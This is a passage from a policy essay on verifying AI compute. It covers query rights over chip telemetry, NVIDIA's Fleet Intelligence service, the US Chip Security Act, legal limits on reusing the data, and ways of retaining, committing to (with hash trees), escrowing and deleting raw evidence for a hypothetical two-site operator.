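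Direct access suits a regulator that expects cheating, because the regulator can check without warning. But the regulator could also look up each tenant's usage out of curiosity, with no more effort than checking for a large training run. Direct access is even harder to justify when the regulator is foreign, because the government of the country hosting the data center may object to another state querying it.

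Rival states are unlikely to let each other's regulators or chip makers query the system, so they may need a treaty body that reads the evidence from both sides and tells its members only whether each side has complied. Its inspectors will be citizens of the member states, so the body has to keep what they learn from reaching their home governments.

Requiring joint authorization can keep any one of these bodies from querying the system alone. For example, a sealed verifier could hold the public keys of a national regulator, a treaty body and a court. Each request states the question, the devices, the dates and the recipient, and each body that agrees signs that exact text. The verifier's program runs the query only if it finds enough valid signatures, and it sends the answer only to the named recipient. The operator can check the program before handing over evidence.

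Requiring more signatures makes abusive requests less likely to be approved, but proper ones more likely to be blocked or delayed. Suppose each body has a 5% chance of approving an abusive request and a 5% chance of failing to approve a proper one in time.

| Signatures required | Chance that an abusive request succeeds | Chance that a proper request fails |
|---|---|---|
| One named body | 5% | 5% |
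| Two of three | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| All three | 0.01% | 14% |

Requiring two of three signatures looks best on these figures, but the figures assume the bodies make mistakes independently, which may not be true of a regulator and a court under the same government. If the signatories are two rival states and a neutral party, this rule would also let the neutral party and one state query the other against its will. States may prefer to require all three signatures and accept more delays.

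A query should not require the operator's signature, because an operator with something to hide would withhold it. The operator could instead have the right to see the request and object within a few days. For checks that depend on surprise, the parties could approve the question a year in advance and let the sealed verifier choose the dates at random.

### What Fleet Intelligence collects

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service for data-center GPUs, began as an optional maintenance tool and is becoming a means of enforcing export controls. When NVIDIA announced it in December 2025, the stated aim was to keep customers' GPUs running well. Less than a year later, NVIDIA said it would require some foreign cloud companies to use it for government audits.

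The customer installs an agent, a small program that reads data from each server but can't change the server's settings. The agent records GPU power, temperature, clock speed, utilization, memory use and errors (NVIDIA, 2026), along with the server's processor, disk and network activity. It normally sends these readings to a cloud service run by NVIDIA, where the customer views them. According to the release notes in NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence*, the service also registers an identifier for each server, lists GPU serial numbers and checks machines against a database of known vulnerabilities.

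These are much the same readings that Rahman and Tajdari used to tell training from other work. If the agent takes them often enough, NVIDIA could probably work out when a customer starts a large training run. There is no evidence that NVIDIA does this. It does say that the service will continuously gather anonymous fault data from all its users to train models that predict failures.

For integrity checks, the agent sends the GPU's signed firmware measurements to NVIDIA's remote attestation service, which returns only a pass or fail to Fleet Intelligence. The dashboard therefore doesn't show the measurements, but NVIDIA still has them because it runs both services. The check runs daily or on demand, and only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs. An operator could enroll H100s, but its inventory of them would depend on what the server's own software reported.

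The open-source agent can also work offline and write its readings to local files. An operator could use that mode to keep its own evidence, but the evidence would lack NVIDIA's signature, which comes from the cloud service.

### Who can read the data

Customers can let other programs fetch their Fleet Intelligence data through an API (programming interface), and can give each access key one of three levels of access. Since version 1.6, the API has offered all of this data, including the running measurements. If an operator gave an export authority a key with full read access for a location audit, the authority could look up utilization too. NVIDIA limits how fast a program can send requests, which protects its servers, but a program can still collect everything over time, so the limit is no substitute for a query budget.

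A tenant that has enrolled its rented machines can share the data with its cloud provider to get faults fixed sooner. NVIDIA's *Cross-Organizational Data Sharing* explains that an administrator at the tenant invites one at the provider and assigns a role. The "Cloud Provider" role shows slightly more hardware detail than the "Viewer" role and lets the provider set its own alerts.

The tenant decides whether to share data but has less control afterwards. Under the option that NVIDIA recommends, the provider's administrator chooses which of its employees can see the data. Each side also sees only its own alert rules, so a provider could set an alert for when a tenant's GPUs cross some threshold without the tenant seeing that rule. This hardly matters for fault repair, but in a regulatory scheme the same design would hide standing queries from the party being monitored.

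Signed inventory reports come closest to the arrangement in which the operator exports evidence. The customer selects a time range and a group of machines, and NVIDIA's service produces a spreadsheet with a signature that covers the whole file and its creation time. Anyone with NVIDIA's public key can check the signature using free software. NVIDIA learns that the customer requested a report, but it need not learn who later checks it.

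NVIDIA's *Reports* states that a valid signature proves that Fleet Intelligence produced the file and that nobody has altered it since. The signature doesn't prove that the inventory is complete, because a customer could select only the machines it wanted to show, and chips it never enrolled wouldn't appear. Nor can the customer redact the file, since deleting a column would invalidate the signature. Recent inventory reports include kernel, firmware and driver versions, so an auditor who only needed serial numbers could also learn which machines had missed an update.

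NVIDIA keeps the data for 365 days unless the customer changes the setting, doesn't publish its signatures in a public log, and asks customers to download reports again if it replaces the signing key.

A location or identity audit needs only a small part of what the service collects.

| Information in Fleet Intelligence | Needed for a location audit? | Needed for an identity audit? |
|---|---|---|
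| Server identifiers and GPU serial numbers | Yes, or a pseudonym for each chip | Yes |
| Firmware pass or fail | Useful, as a sign that nobody has tampered with the device | Useful |
| Customer's location groups | Only as a claim to check | No |
| Exact driver, firmware and kernel versions | No | No, if the verifier checks them |
| Known vulnerabilities | No | No |
| Utilization, power, temperature and clock speed | No | No |
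| Faults, disk use and network traffic | No | No |

A location audit also needs a physical measurement that groupings and inventories can't provide, such as the timed, signed replies that landmarks collect. NVIDIA could build a much narrower audit mode that sends these replies and a device identity but keeps the rest of the telemetry on site.

### The November 2026 requirement

On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for "non-US Neocloud providers", cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in AI computing. It described Fleet Intelligence as a tool that "enables customers to verify the identity and location of their products". NVIDIA also said that it would keep visiting customers' sites to check that its products were still there. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export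 controls, conducts audits.

The service covers more than 100,000 GPUs, equal to about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips Epoch AI counts worldwide. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that NVIDIA didn't give a start date or say how it will verify location. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that the company hasn't disclosed any penalties.

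NVIDIA may not need formal penalties to get companies to enroll in its Fleet Intelligence tool. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, citing Bloomberg, reports that NVIDIA had already made enrollment a condition for Southeast Asian companies seeking official partner status, which brings preferred access to its chips. Martin (2026) interviewed Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an NVIDIA partner with a hub in Malaysia, for *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Rudometkin called the new rules "another hurdle" but said his company would adopt the tool if that helped its customers get approval for GPUs. A company can still refuse to enroll, but it may lose its supply of chips.

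Sources disagree about whether NVIDIA sees where customers' chips are. The announcement describes customers verifying the locations. The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance*, a Bloomberg report, likewise says the cloud companies provide the location information for US government audits. But TechRadar interprets the requirement as letting NVIDIA verify locations itself. Tom's Hardware reports that the service gathers the locations of individual accelerators, but that NVIDIA doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer.

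The design of the service explains some of the confusion. In an early version, customers sorted their machines into "compute zones", and NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* gives data centers, states and countries as examples. NVIDIA's cloud stored those labels, but customers supplied them, so a company could have put a server in Shanghai into a zone called "Johor". Since version 1.4.1 the agent has assigned the zones, though it still runs on the customer's machine. Tom's Hardware reports that NVIDIA has also developed a way to estimate location from telemetry and network delays. According to Infobae, NVIDIA confirmed to Reuters that the tool could show which country chips were in.

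NVIDIA receives the readings, the zone labels and the network connection they arrive on, so it can probably see at least the country of most chips that send data to its cloud. Its announcement leaves open whether its employees may look at this information or give it to BIS without the customer's agreement. Until a contract or law settles that, enrolled operators should assume NVIDIA knows roughly where their chips are.

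Governments outside the US also want such information. Malaysia's trade minister has urged NVIDIA to disclose which companies buy its GPUs so that the country can prevent unauthorized re-exports, as Lowyat.NET reports in *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. A chip maker that holds records about customers in dozens of countries can expect requests from many governments, including some that are rivals.

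### The Chip Security Act

A US bill, the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), would give the Commerce Department its own powers over location checks. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it on May 15, 2025, with sponsors from both parties. A House committee approved an amended version 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. Supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defense bill. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), proposed in June, shows how the act would assign query rights.

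Within a year of the law taking effect, Commerce would have to require a security mechanism on advanced AI chips sent abroad, so that it could reliably tell whether someone had illegally diverted them. The mechanism could be periodic inspections, periodic statements from a US-based or otherwise reliable company that controls the chips, or signals timed by a trusted landmark to check the chips' location. Commerce could choose different methods for different regions and companies. The rules would not apply to chips in the United States.

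The Commerce Department could keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, and could demand information for it from anyone involved in the chip's design, manufacture, sale, physical security, distribution or export. This power is much broader than a right to ask whether a chip is outside a particular country, because a complete record would list every foreign operator's inventory.

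The duty to report problems has weakened in successive drafts. A House amendment (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) would have required export license holders to promptly report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. The committee's March 2026 version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), directed Commerce to write a rule that "includes" a reporting requirement. In June the wording was changed to "may include", which would make the requirement optional.

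Both 2026 texts would require a report when a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted. A chip that stopped responding could therefore count against an innocent operator. If chips at North and South dropped out at the rate in the earlier inventory example, about three a day would stop responding. The drafts allow "reasonable time" to check or repair the mechanism before reporting, and the final rule should specify how many days that is.

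When Commerce later develops stronger mechanisms, it would have to prioritize reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks, ask the public how companies should share information securely, and explain how the rules work in countries that restrict the export of data. The June text relies on existing export-control law for secrecy and doesn't say that Commerce may use the location record only to detect smuggling.

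Laiba Rehman, a blogger who says she has no legal experience, thinks the bill is too weak. Her most practical criticism is that "periodic" inspections need not be a surprise, so an operator could move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrived. She would also make the location record mandatory, partly because it could help verify a future treaty. The record may well help with that, but using it this way would mean taking data that companies handed over for export control and using it to enforce different rules. Congress should decide openly whether to allow this before Commerce collects the data.

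The bill is close to passing. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval it needed agreed on December 3, 2026, to include it in the defense package. People familiar with the talks told her that the bill had changed very little, but negotiators had not yet released the final text, and both chambers still had to pass the package. According to a Reuters summary in The Standard, chip makers would have to notify the government of suspected diversion. If so, the final text may be stricter about reporting than the June draft.

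### Arguments about tracking and backdoors

The bill's sponsors argue that the United States shouldn't export advanced chips without knowing where they end up. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), chairman Brian Mast said the country needed confidence that the chips would not reach the Chinese military. Huizenga presented the bill as a way to spread good security practices, and John Moolenaar, another sponsor, said it would make smuggling harder.

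The strongest objection to a location check is that location doesn't show who is using a chip. A Chinese company can rent a GPU that never leaves Malaysia. BIS issued rules against this kind of remote access in November 2026, and NVIDIA said it would apply them worldwide. To enforce them, officials need information about tenants, which is usually more sensitive than the country a chip is in. The sponsors can fairly answer that a location check still makes physical smuggling harder, but the check should not become a pretext for collecting tenant records.

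The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chip companies including NVIDIA, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), NVIDIA representatives told Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, that the company could meet the requirements. Foster acknowledged that they never put this in writing, and NVIDIA didn't respond to reporters' questions about it. His account fits the earlier demonstration on H100s and makes "infeasible" hard to defend. "Untested" is still reasonable, since nobody has shown that the method works at scale against smugglers who extract keys from chips.

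Infobae reports that in October 2026 NVIDIA described the smuggling found so far as insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already has. But the cases investigators find are only a minimum. Tom's Hardware reports that US prosecutors have accused people associated with the server maker Super Micro of helping divert about $2.5 billion worth of NVIDIA-powered servers, allegedly using dummy servers to deceive inspectors while the real ones went to China. If the allegation is true, it is a good argument for challenging the chips themselves as well as counting servers.

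The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, concluded in September 2026 that signal-based checks were also the cheapest of the bill's options, according to MIT Technology Review as cited by Infobae. MIT Technology Review also considers them the hardest to evade. Their low cost creates a risk for operators, because each extra query costs almost nothing and a landmark can send one every minute, whereas an inspector may visit once a year. If lawmakers choose signals for their cost, they should also limit how often anyone may send them.

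China's objection is about control. On July 31, 2025, the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA over possible backdoors (hidden ways to access or control a device) in the H20, a GPU designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American calls for tracking features and claims that the technology to locate chips and shut them down remotely was already mature, and it demanded an explanation and supporting documents.

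NVIDIA denied that its chips contained backdoors, and in its December 2025 announcement of Fleet Intelligence it repeated that its GPUs have no hardware tracking technology, kill switches (ways to disable a chip remotely) or backdoors. The best technical reply to China is that a location check requires none of these, because the challenge and signed reply need not include any command that the chip would obey.

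The Chinese regulator still has reason to worry about later changes. A buyer that can't inspect NVIDIA's proprietary firmware can't be sure what the firmware will do after the next update. The Chip Security Act's June text states that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch, which is weaker than banning kill switches. Foster also plans to propose a stricter bill in 2027, under which each advanced chip would have to verify a license before going online. Whoever issued those licenses could stop a chip by refusing to renew its license.

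An operator could address some of this mistrust by passing all location messages through its own relay, which would block everything except a challenge and a reply of fixed length. The relay would add a little delay, but an extra 0.1 milliseconds on the round trip would widen the possible distance by only 10 to 15 km, which rarely matters for a country-level claim. The relay wouldn't reveal hidden functions inside the chip, so a military buyer might remain unconvinced. For commercial operators, it would at least keep the location service from being used as a control channel.

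### Legal limits on reuse

A sealed verifier can reject improper queries, but the operator depends on the law to control how people use the verifier's answers.

The U.S. Chip Security Act would rely on 50 U.S.C. 4820(h), the confidentiality rule in export-control law. The rule bars the Commerce Department from publicly releasing information it obtains through license applications, reporting requirements and enforcement, even in response to a freedom-of-information request, unless the Secretary of Commerce decides that release is in the national interest.

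The same law also gives Congress and other enforcement agencies access. Commerce can't use it to withhold information from Congress. The chair or senior minority member of a committee with jurisdiction can request the records, and the full committee can disclose confidential material if it decides that secrecy would harm the national interest. With some exceptions, federal officials who obtain information relevant to enforcing export rules must share it with the other agencies that enforce them.

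This protects an operator from a competitor that files a public records request, but it does little to limit reuse inside the government. Officials could take a location record collected for a smuggling check and use it in an unrelated export case against the same company. The provision also does not govern what NVIDIA does with its own copy, which depends mainly on its contracts and on other laws, such as trade secret law.

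Article 78 of the EU's AI Act comes closer to limiting the purpose of a query. Authorities applying the Act may request only data strictly necessary to assess risk and exercise their powers. They must protect trade secrets, keep the data secure and delete it once they no longer need it for its original purpose. Article 53 applies the same confidentiality duties to documentation from developers of general-purpose AI models. A European regulator that needed only to know whether a run had passed the compute threshold would therefore struggle to justify asking for a year of utilization records.

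Article 78 also has exceptions. Authorities may exchange information and warnings with one another, and the European Commission and member states may share confidential information with regulators in other countries under an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. The article covers only information that authorities obtain in applying the AI Act. A US export audit of a European cloud company takes place under different law, so the company probably couldn't rely on Article 78 to restrict what BIS did with the result.

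A law on hardware verification should state how each answer may be used and hold everyone who receives a copy to that limit. It should also state whether an agency may use the answer in a different kind of case. Otherwise an operator that agrees to an export check can't know whether it is also supplying evidence for a tax investigation or a procurement dispute.

### Query rights for the two-site operator

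Suppose North and South are outside the United States and their operator falls under NVIDIA's new requirement. A sealed verifier at the sites holds the evidence and accepts only the questions below. The operator sees every request, but sees those for surprise checks only when the check begins.

| Who may ask | Permitted question | When | Who else learns about the query | If the operator refuses | Only permitted use |
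|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National AI regulator | Has any run passed 10^26 operations? | Quarterly, with an alert at 5 × 10^25 | The operator | The regulator may inspect | Enforcing the notice rule |
| US export authority | Were all registered chips outside country X? | Checked daily, reported quarterly; failures after 14 days for repair | The operator and its national regulator | The authority treats the chips as missing | Detecting diversion |
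| US export authority | Does any tenant appear on the list of prohibited users? | Quarterly, and when the list changes | The operator and its national regulator | The authority may suspend new export licenses | Enforcing remote-access rules |
| Chip maker | What fault did this device report? | When the operator requests support | The operator | The device gets no support | Repair |
| Tenant | Do the chips I rent run approved firmware? | At any time | The operator | The tenant may end its contract | Protecting the tenant's work |
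| Treaty body | How many accelerators are there, to the nearest 10,000? | Yearly | The operator and its government | The body informs member states | Checking declared national capacity |
| Any two of the regulator, the treaty body and a court | How many operations did this run use? | After a failed or missing answer | The operator and all three bodies | The court may order an inspection | Deciding that case |

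Both questions from the export authority have only one lawful answer, so the authority learns nothing new from frequent checks on an operator that complies. The verifier can answer the tenant question inside the facility by comparing names on the authority's list with those in the operator's contracts, so that only a yes or no leaves. The answer may be wrong if the operator enters a tenant's name incorrectly, so an occasional audit of contracts would still be necessary.

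Suppose the authority hears in May that a prohibited company is using North through an intermediary. It asks how many chips the operator's one foreign tenant rents. The verifier refuses to disclose the figure, 2,000, because that question isn't in the table. The authority can instead add the suspected intermediary to its list and ask the permitted question again. A yes gives it grounds to open an investigation. If the answer is no, the authority has learned nothing about the tenant's size, and the operator has a record of what it asked.

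## Keeping, sealing or deleting raw evidence

In the operator's scheme, the question of how many operations a run used comes up only after an answer has failed or gone missing. By then the run may be months old, and the verifier can answer only if somebody kept the readings. Suppose the June 30 report puts a run across both sites at 1.02 × 10^26 operations. The operator replies that the program double-counted 75 days of work by 2,000 chips when the chips moved from South to North. If so, the true total is about 9.7 × 10^25, and the operator broke no rule. The chips' own readings could settle the dispute, but without them the regulator has to take one side's word.

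But the readings also show when each tenant trained and how hard it used its chips, and they put the operator at risk for as long as they exist. A thief can steal them, a court can order their holder to produce them in an unrelated case, and a later government can use them for a purpose nobody agreed to.

### Four ways to hold the evidence

| Arrangement | What happens in a later dispute | Who could misuse the records | How the evidence could disappear |
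|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate deletion | Nobody can recheck the answer | Nobody | It is already gone |
| The verifier stores it | The verifier rechecks its own copy | The verifier's staff, thieves, and courts with power over the verifier | The verifier loses it |
| The operator stores it and publishes a commitment | Anyone shown a record can tell whether it has changed | Thieves, and courts with power over the operator | The operator destroys it |
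| Encrypted escrow with several keys | Enough key holders open it together | Key holders who conspire | Too many key holders lose their keys |

Raw evidence can be deleted immediately when a new measurement would be as good as the old one. For example, if someone doubts that a chip is outside country X, a landmark can challenge the chip again. Immediate deletion doesn't work for evidence of a past training run, because the run can't be measured again.

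A verifier that stores everything would hold far more than most disputes need, and one break-in could expose every operator in the country. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud providers instead calculate each customer's total compute from allocation logs and billing records and report it twice a year to the US export authority or an accredited auditor. The providers would have to keep the logs themselves for at least six months. The authority would still receive a total for every customer, which is more than anyone would receive under the two-site operator's scheme.

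Baker and colleagues also favor local storage, because the training data and user prompts that a verifier needs to re-run declared work may include medical records or classified intelligence. They suggest that tenants could keep their own logs and submit them when asked, and that the data could be kept for only a few days if the checks find no discrepancy. Even such brief storage may conflict with contracts, because some AI companies let customers choose to have none of their data retained.

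Escrow prevents any one body from opening stored records alone. The sealed verifier encrypts each day's readings under a new key and splits the key among several bodies. To let any two of three bodies recover the key, it can make the key the height where a straight line crosses the vertical axis. If the key is 7, the verifier picks a random slope, say 3, and gives each body one of the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16) on the line y = 7 + 3x. Any two points determine the line and therefore the key. A single point is consistent with every possible key, so one body alone learns nothing about it. Real systems use very large numbers and remainder arithmetic. If the bodies are in different countries, no single court can compel enough of them to open the records.

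The last two arrangements combine well. The operator stores the encrypted records at North and South, publishes a cryptographic commitment to them, and gives the key shares to the regulator, the treaty body and the court that already authorize unusual queries.

### A hash tree, step by step

A commitment to millions of readings is usually a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree. For example, four records, r1 to r4, might each hold one chip's readings for one minute.

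1. The operator adds a random value to each record and hashes the result, which gives h1, h2, h3 and h4.
2. It joins neighboring hashes and hashes each pair: h12 = H(h1, h2) and h34 = H(h3, h4), where H is the hash function.
3. It does the same with those two results to get the root, R = H(h12, h34).
4. It publishes R and keeps everything else.

Suppose a later dispute concerns r3. The operator reveals r3, its random value and two hashes, h4 and h12. The reader calculates h3 from r3 and its random value, h34 from h3 and h4, and then R from h12 and h34. If the result equals the published root, the record has not changed since publication. The other three records stay secret. The random values stop a reader from testing guesses against the hashes, as in the joint total for North and South.

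Suppose that each of the operator's 24,576 devices reports 50 metrics a minute at 16 bytes each. That is 800 bytes per device per minute, or about 28 GB a day and 10.3 TB a year across all devices. One 32-byte root covers a day, so a year of roots takes up less than 12 kilobytes. Six two-terabyte drives would hold the year's raw data and cost $540 at the price Baker and colleagues used, $90 a drive. They estimate that storing usage data adds about 0.01% or less to the cost of running a large model on that data.

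The day's tree has 35.4 million records and needs 26 levels, so the operator can prove that any one record is in the tree with 26 hashes, or 832 bytes. Doubling the number of records would add one more hash. *Right to History* (2026), a design for recording what AI agents do, cites earlier work in which a log of 80 million events needed 3 kilobytes of proof. If each record covered a chip's whole day, the proof would shrink to 15 hashes, but the operator would have to reveal all 1,440 minutes of the chip's data to settle a dispute about one minute.

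The operator must publish each root in a place where the operator can't replace it later. Timestamping services, for example, have printed such hashes in newspapers. In *Mandato* (2026), another log for AI agents, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, so nobody can insert or change an entry without altering every later one. An outside service timestamps the roots at intervals. Under European law, a timestamp from a qualified provider carries a presumption of integrity. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) recommends an append-only log that exposes any later deletion, and has the checker confirm that the timestamp predates the dispute.

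The size of an encrypted record can reveal something about its contents. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (2025) gives the example of hospital logs in which a longer entry may mean a scan or a long clinical note. Compressed telemetry has the same weakness, because an idle chip's unchanging readings shrink more than a busy chip's. Every record should therefore be 800 bytes long, whatever the chip was doing.

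### What a commitment can't prove

A root shows that records haven't changed since the operator published it, but not that they were true. If software at North reports 20% utilization for chips that are running at 40%, the tree will preserve the wrong figure. The commitment still makes lying harder, because the operator has to settle on its false figures within a day, before it knows which ones an inspector will compare with the power meter or the tenants' bills.

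A root also doesn't show that the records are complete. The parties can partly fix this by giving every registered chip a place in the tree for every minute of the day. The operator then has to mark a gap whenever a chip produces no record, and can't later claim that the chip was never on the list. This doesn't reveal unregistered chips, because they have no place in the tree. The operator could also publish two roots for the same day and later use whichever suited it, unless everyone accepts only the first root posted for that day in a shared log.

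The records behind a root may no longer exist. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking outsourced AI training, assumes that the provider keeps its evidence available, and it offers no data privacy during a dispute. It does have a useful safeguard: it randomly selects the intervals to check only after the provider has posted its commitments. A sealed verifier at North and South could do the same each quarter by asking for 1,000 random records from the past year and checking them against the roots. If one full day of records were missing, the verifier would have a 94% chance of noticing, but it would probably miss the loss of a single hour on a few chips.

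Hashes also let the operator store much less. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could choose a random sample of hashes without seeing the data, and the operator would keep only the matching records. The operator shouldn't choose the sample itself, even by a fixed rule such as keeping every record whose hash falls in a certain range. It could make tiny changes to a record until its hash fell inside or outside that range, as it preferred.

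Keeping one record in 1,000 would reduce the two-site operator's archive to 28 megabytes a day. Those roughly 35,000 readings would still give average utilization to within about half a percentage point, so a sample can be used to challenge a total. But a thief would also learn nearly as much about overall utilization from the sample as from the full archive. In a dispute about what one chip did in one minute, there is a 999 in 1,000 chance that the relevant record was not kept.

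### Training snapshots kept for an inspector

Storing evidence of training for later inspection is an older idea than most of the schemes described so far. Shavit (2023) proposed that chips should save snapshots of a model's weights at random moments during training. The operator would keep the snapshots in its own storage, and the chip or a trusted server would hold only their hashes. The developer would also keep a transcript of each run, detailed enough to prove how the run had produced the weights in the snapshots. Inspectors would later match snapshots to transcripts and check the transcripts in a trusted cluster. A snapshot that matched no declared run would be evidence of a hidden run.

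Separating the data from the hashes made sense because snapshots are so large. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so a full copy would be larger than a day of telemetry from both sites. One copy from each of the operator's chips could fill two petabytes. But the operator would be storing a history of its model weights, perhaps its most valuable secret, for an inspection that might never happen.

Later frameworks kept the trusted cluster and the partial re-runs but changed where the evidence comes from and how long it must last. Baker and colleagues add meters and network taps outside the chips, so verification doesn't rely entirely on the chips' own records. Scher and Thiergart describe an option that moves the snapshots to a secure processor beside the chip, which can compare the chip's memory with the declared workload. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes producing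 a receipt for each workload and combining many receipts into one claim, such as "this set of chips did no AI work this month".

With receipts, an operator could delete the bulky evidence as soon as the check was over, but I think that would be too hasty.

A receipt records the checker's result, including any mistakes in it. If someone found in September that the counting program had missed a number format since March, nobody could work out the correct total from the receipts.

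### Sensitive documents that stay on the premises

Nuclear inspectors have long examined sensitive information that they may not take away. The IAEA's model safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/153, limits the agency to the minimum information it needs. Under paragraph 8, a state can ask inspectors to examine particularly sensitive design information on its own premises instead of sending it to the agency, provided that the information remains available there for further examination. Fischer, Szasz and Goldblat explain that the state may also ask for a special accounting area, or "black box", around a commercially sensitive part of a plant, which routine inspections normally leave out.

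The rule works for nuclear plants because inspectors can compare the documents with the plant. Paragraph 48 allows them to visit and verify the design, and a state can't easily move pipes and walls to match a forged drawing. Inspectors can also measure the nuclear material themselves, check the instruments and apply seals. Where the United States shields something sensitive from inspectors, the site must make a reasonable effort to let them collect the necessary data another way, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *IAEA Safeguards*.

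Inspectors can check some data center records against the site itself, as they can with plant drawings. At South, an inspector can read the cabling map, follow a few cables and leave the map behind. Utilization logs are harder to check because the operator can edit a file without leaving a trace, and an inspector who arrives in June has nothing to compare March's log with. A published root partly makes up for this, because a log at North that matches its root is as reliable as a copy that left the building in March. But the root can't replace independent measurements, for which the verifier would need its own sealed meter running at the time. Even a good power meter gives only a rough idea of how much computing took place.

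A "black box" for a military tenant, meaning a hall closed to inspectors, would be weaker still. Nuclear inspectors can account for the material entering and leaving a closed area, but nobody can count the computing operations in a closed hall from outside. The parties would have to assume that the hall ran at full capacity, or keep it too small to complete a large run.

The treaty model also requires states to keep their nuclear records for at least five years. Those records cover material that may still exist decades later, whereas a utilization log loses most of its value to a regulator once the run is over and the time for objections has passed.

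### What a signed report implies about stored data

A signer may need to keep records after issuing a signed report. NVIDIA promises that if customers download an old inventory report again after the signing key changes, the new file will match the old one byte for byte, with a new signature. To do this, NVIDIA has to store either the finished file or all the data that went into it.

The service collects activity readings as well as inventory data. NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* also lists public and private network addresses and the time each machine last started. NVIDIA's *Settings* describes a single retention period for the service, 365 days by default. A customer who keeps a year of data to reproduce an inventory may therefore also keep a year of activity records.

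The promise and the retention period can also conflict. Suppose the operator downloads a report on the first quarter of 2027, and a thief steals the signing key in April 2028. By then, the underlying data would have expired under the default setting, so NVIDIA could reproduce the report only if it had kept the data or the file for longer.

Old signatures would also be doubtful, because the thief could sign a false report and backdate it. Without a public log of NVIDIA's signatures, an auditor would have no independent record of which report came first. An auditor can avoid this problem by keeping the original file and publishing its hash with an outside timestamp on the day the file arrives.

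### A retention schedule for North and South

The periods below assume quarterly reports and give each side 90 days to object.

| Evidence | Where it stays | Ordinary period |
|---|---|---|
| Readings for each minute | Encrypted at both sites | 90 days after the report that covers them |
| Firmware measurements | Encrypted at both sites | 90 days after the report that covers them |
| Daily totals for each chip and run | Encrypted at both sites | 90 days after the report that covers the end of the run |
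| Final total of a run | Sealed verifier | As long as anyone might train the saved model further |
| Timings from location checks that passed | Sealed verifier | 14 days |
| Data for re-running declared work | Tenant's or operator's storage | 7 days after the check passes |
| Signed answers | Regulator and operator | Five years |
| Daily roots | Public log | Permanently |

The minute-by-minute readings would be deleted after about 180 days, so the archive would never exceed about 5.1 TB unless a hold stopped their deletion. The daily totals have to be kept longer because a run at South could take 353 days to reach 10^26 operations. At 32 bytes per chip, they take up less than a megabyte a day. The timings can be deleted sooner because a landmark can always repeat the measurement.

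A hold stops scheduled deletion. It should begin automatically when an answer fails or doesn't arrive, when either side objects, or when someone reports an error in the counting program or a compromised key. Two of the three key-holding bodies could also order one. The operator needs the same right to start a hold, since the readings may clear it of wrongdoing, but it should not be able to end a hold alone.

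Each hold should cover whole days at both sites, because a hold on 2,000 particular chips would reveal which tenant was under suspicion. A full quarter's evidence takes up only about 2.5 TB. Each hold should lapse after 90 days unless the court renews it. Otherwise, a regulator could turn temporary storage into a permanent archive. The verifier would record every hold alongside its log of queries, and the dispute procedure would determine who may open the held records.

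**Proof of deletion.** The parties can prove that a particular device erased the key to a file, but nobody can prove that no copy of the file exists anywhere. Splitting the key makes deletion harder to prove. If any two of three bodies can recover the key, one body's deletion does not prevent recovery when the other two keep their shares. If recovery required all three shares, one deletion would be enough, but one careless body could also destroy the evidence early by losing its share.

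A better design adds a fourth piece, held by the sealed verifier, without which the other pieces are useless. The verifier erases its piece on schedule and signs a statement naming the day covered and the program that erased it. A second verifier at the other site must hold a copy of the piece, so that one hardware failure doesn't destroy evidence during a hold. The deletion counts only once both verifiers have erased their copies.

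Encrypted records can remain on old backup tapes, because erasing the key makes them unreadable. The verifier's piece of the key must never enter a backup. The hardware also has to prevent the operator from restoring an earlier state of the verifier's memory, which would recover an erased key.

None of these measures affects copies held outside the scheme. If the operator enrolls in Fleet Intelligence and keeps the default setting, NVIDIA's cloud will hold activity data for about six months after the sites have erased theirs. The operator should shorten that period to match the sites' own, if the terms of mandatory enrollment allow it. The operator's billing records will still show how many chip-hours each tenant bought, and tax law may require the operator to keep them for years. The deletion statement should therefore name the systems it covers.

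## Auditing queries and detecting misuse

Scheduled deletion limits how long anyone can misuse the operator's readings, but one improper query can do harm before deletion. The sealed verifier at North and South answers only the queries that its table of query rights permits. It can't detect why an official makes a permitted query or what the recipient does with the answer, so someone outside the requesting agency has to check both.

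### Four kinds of misuse

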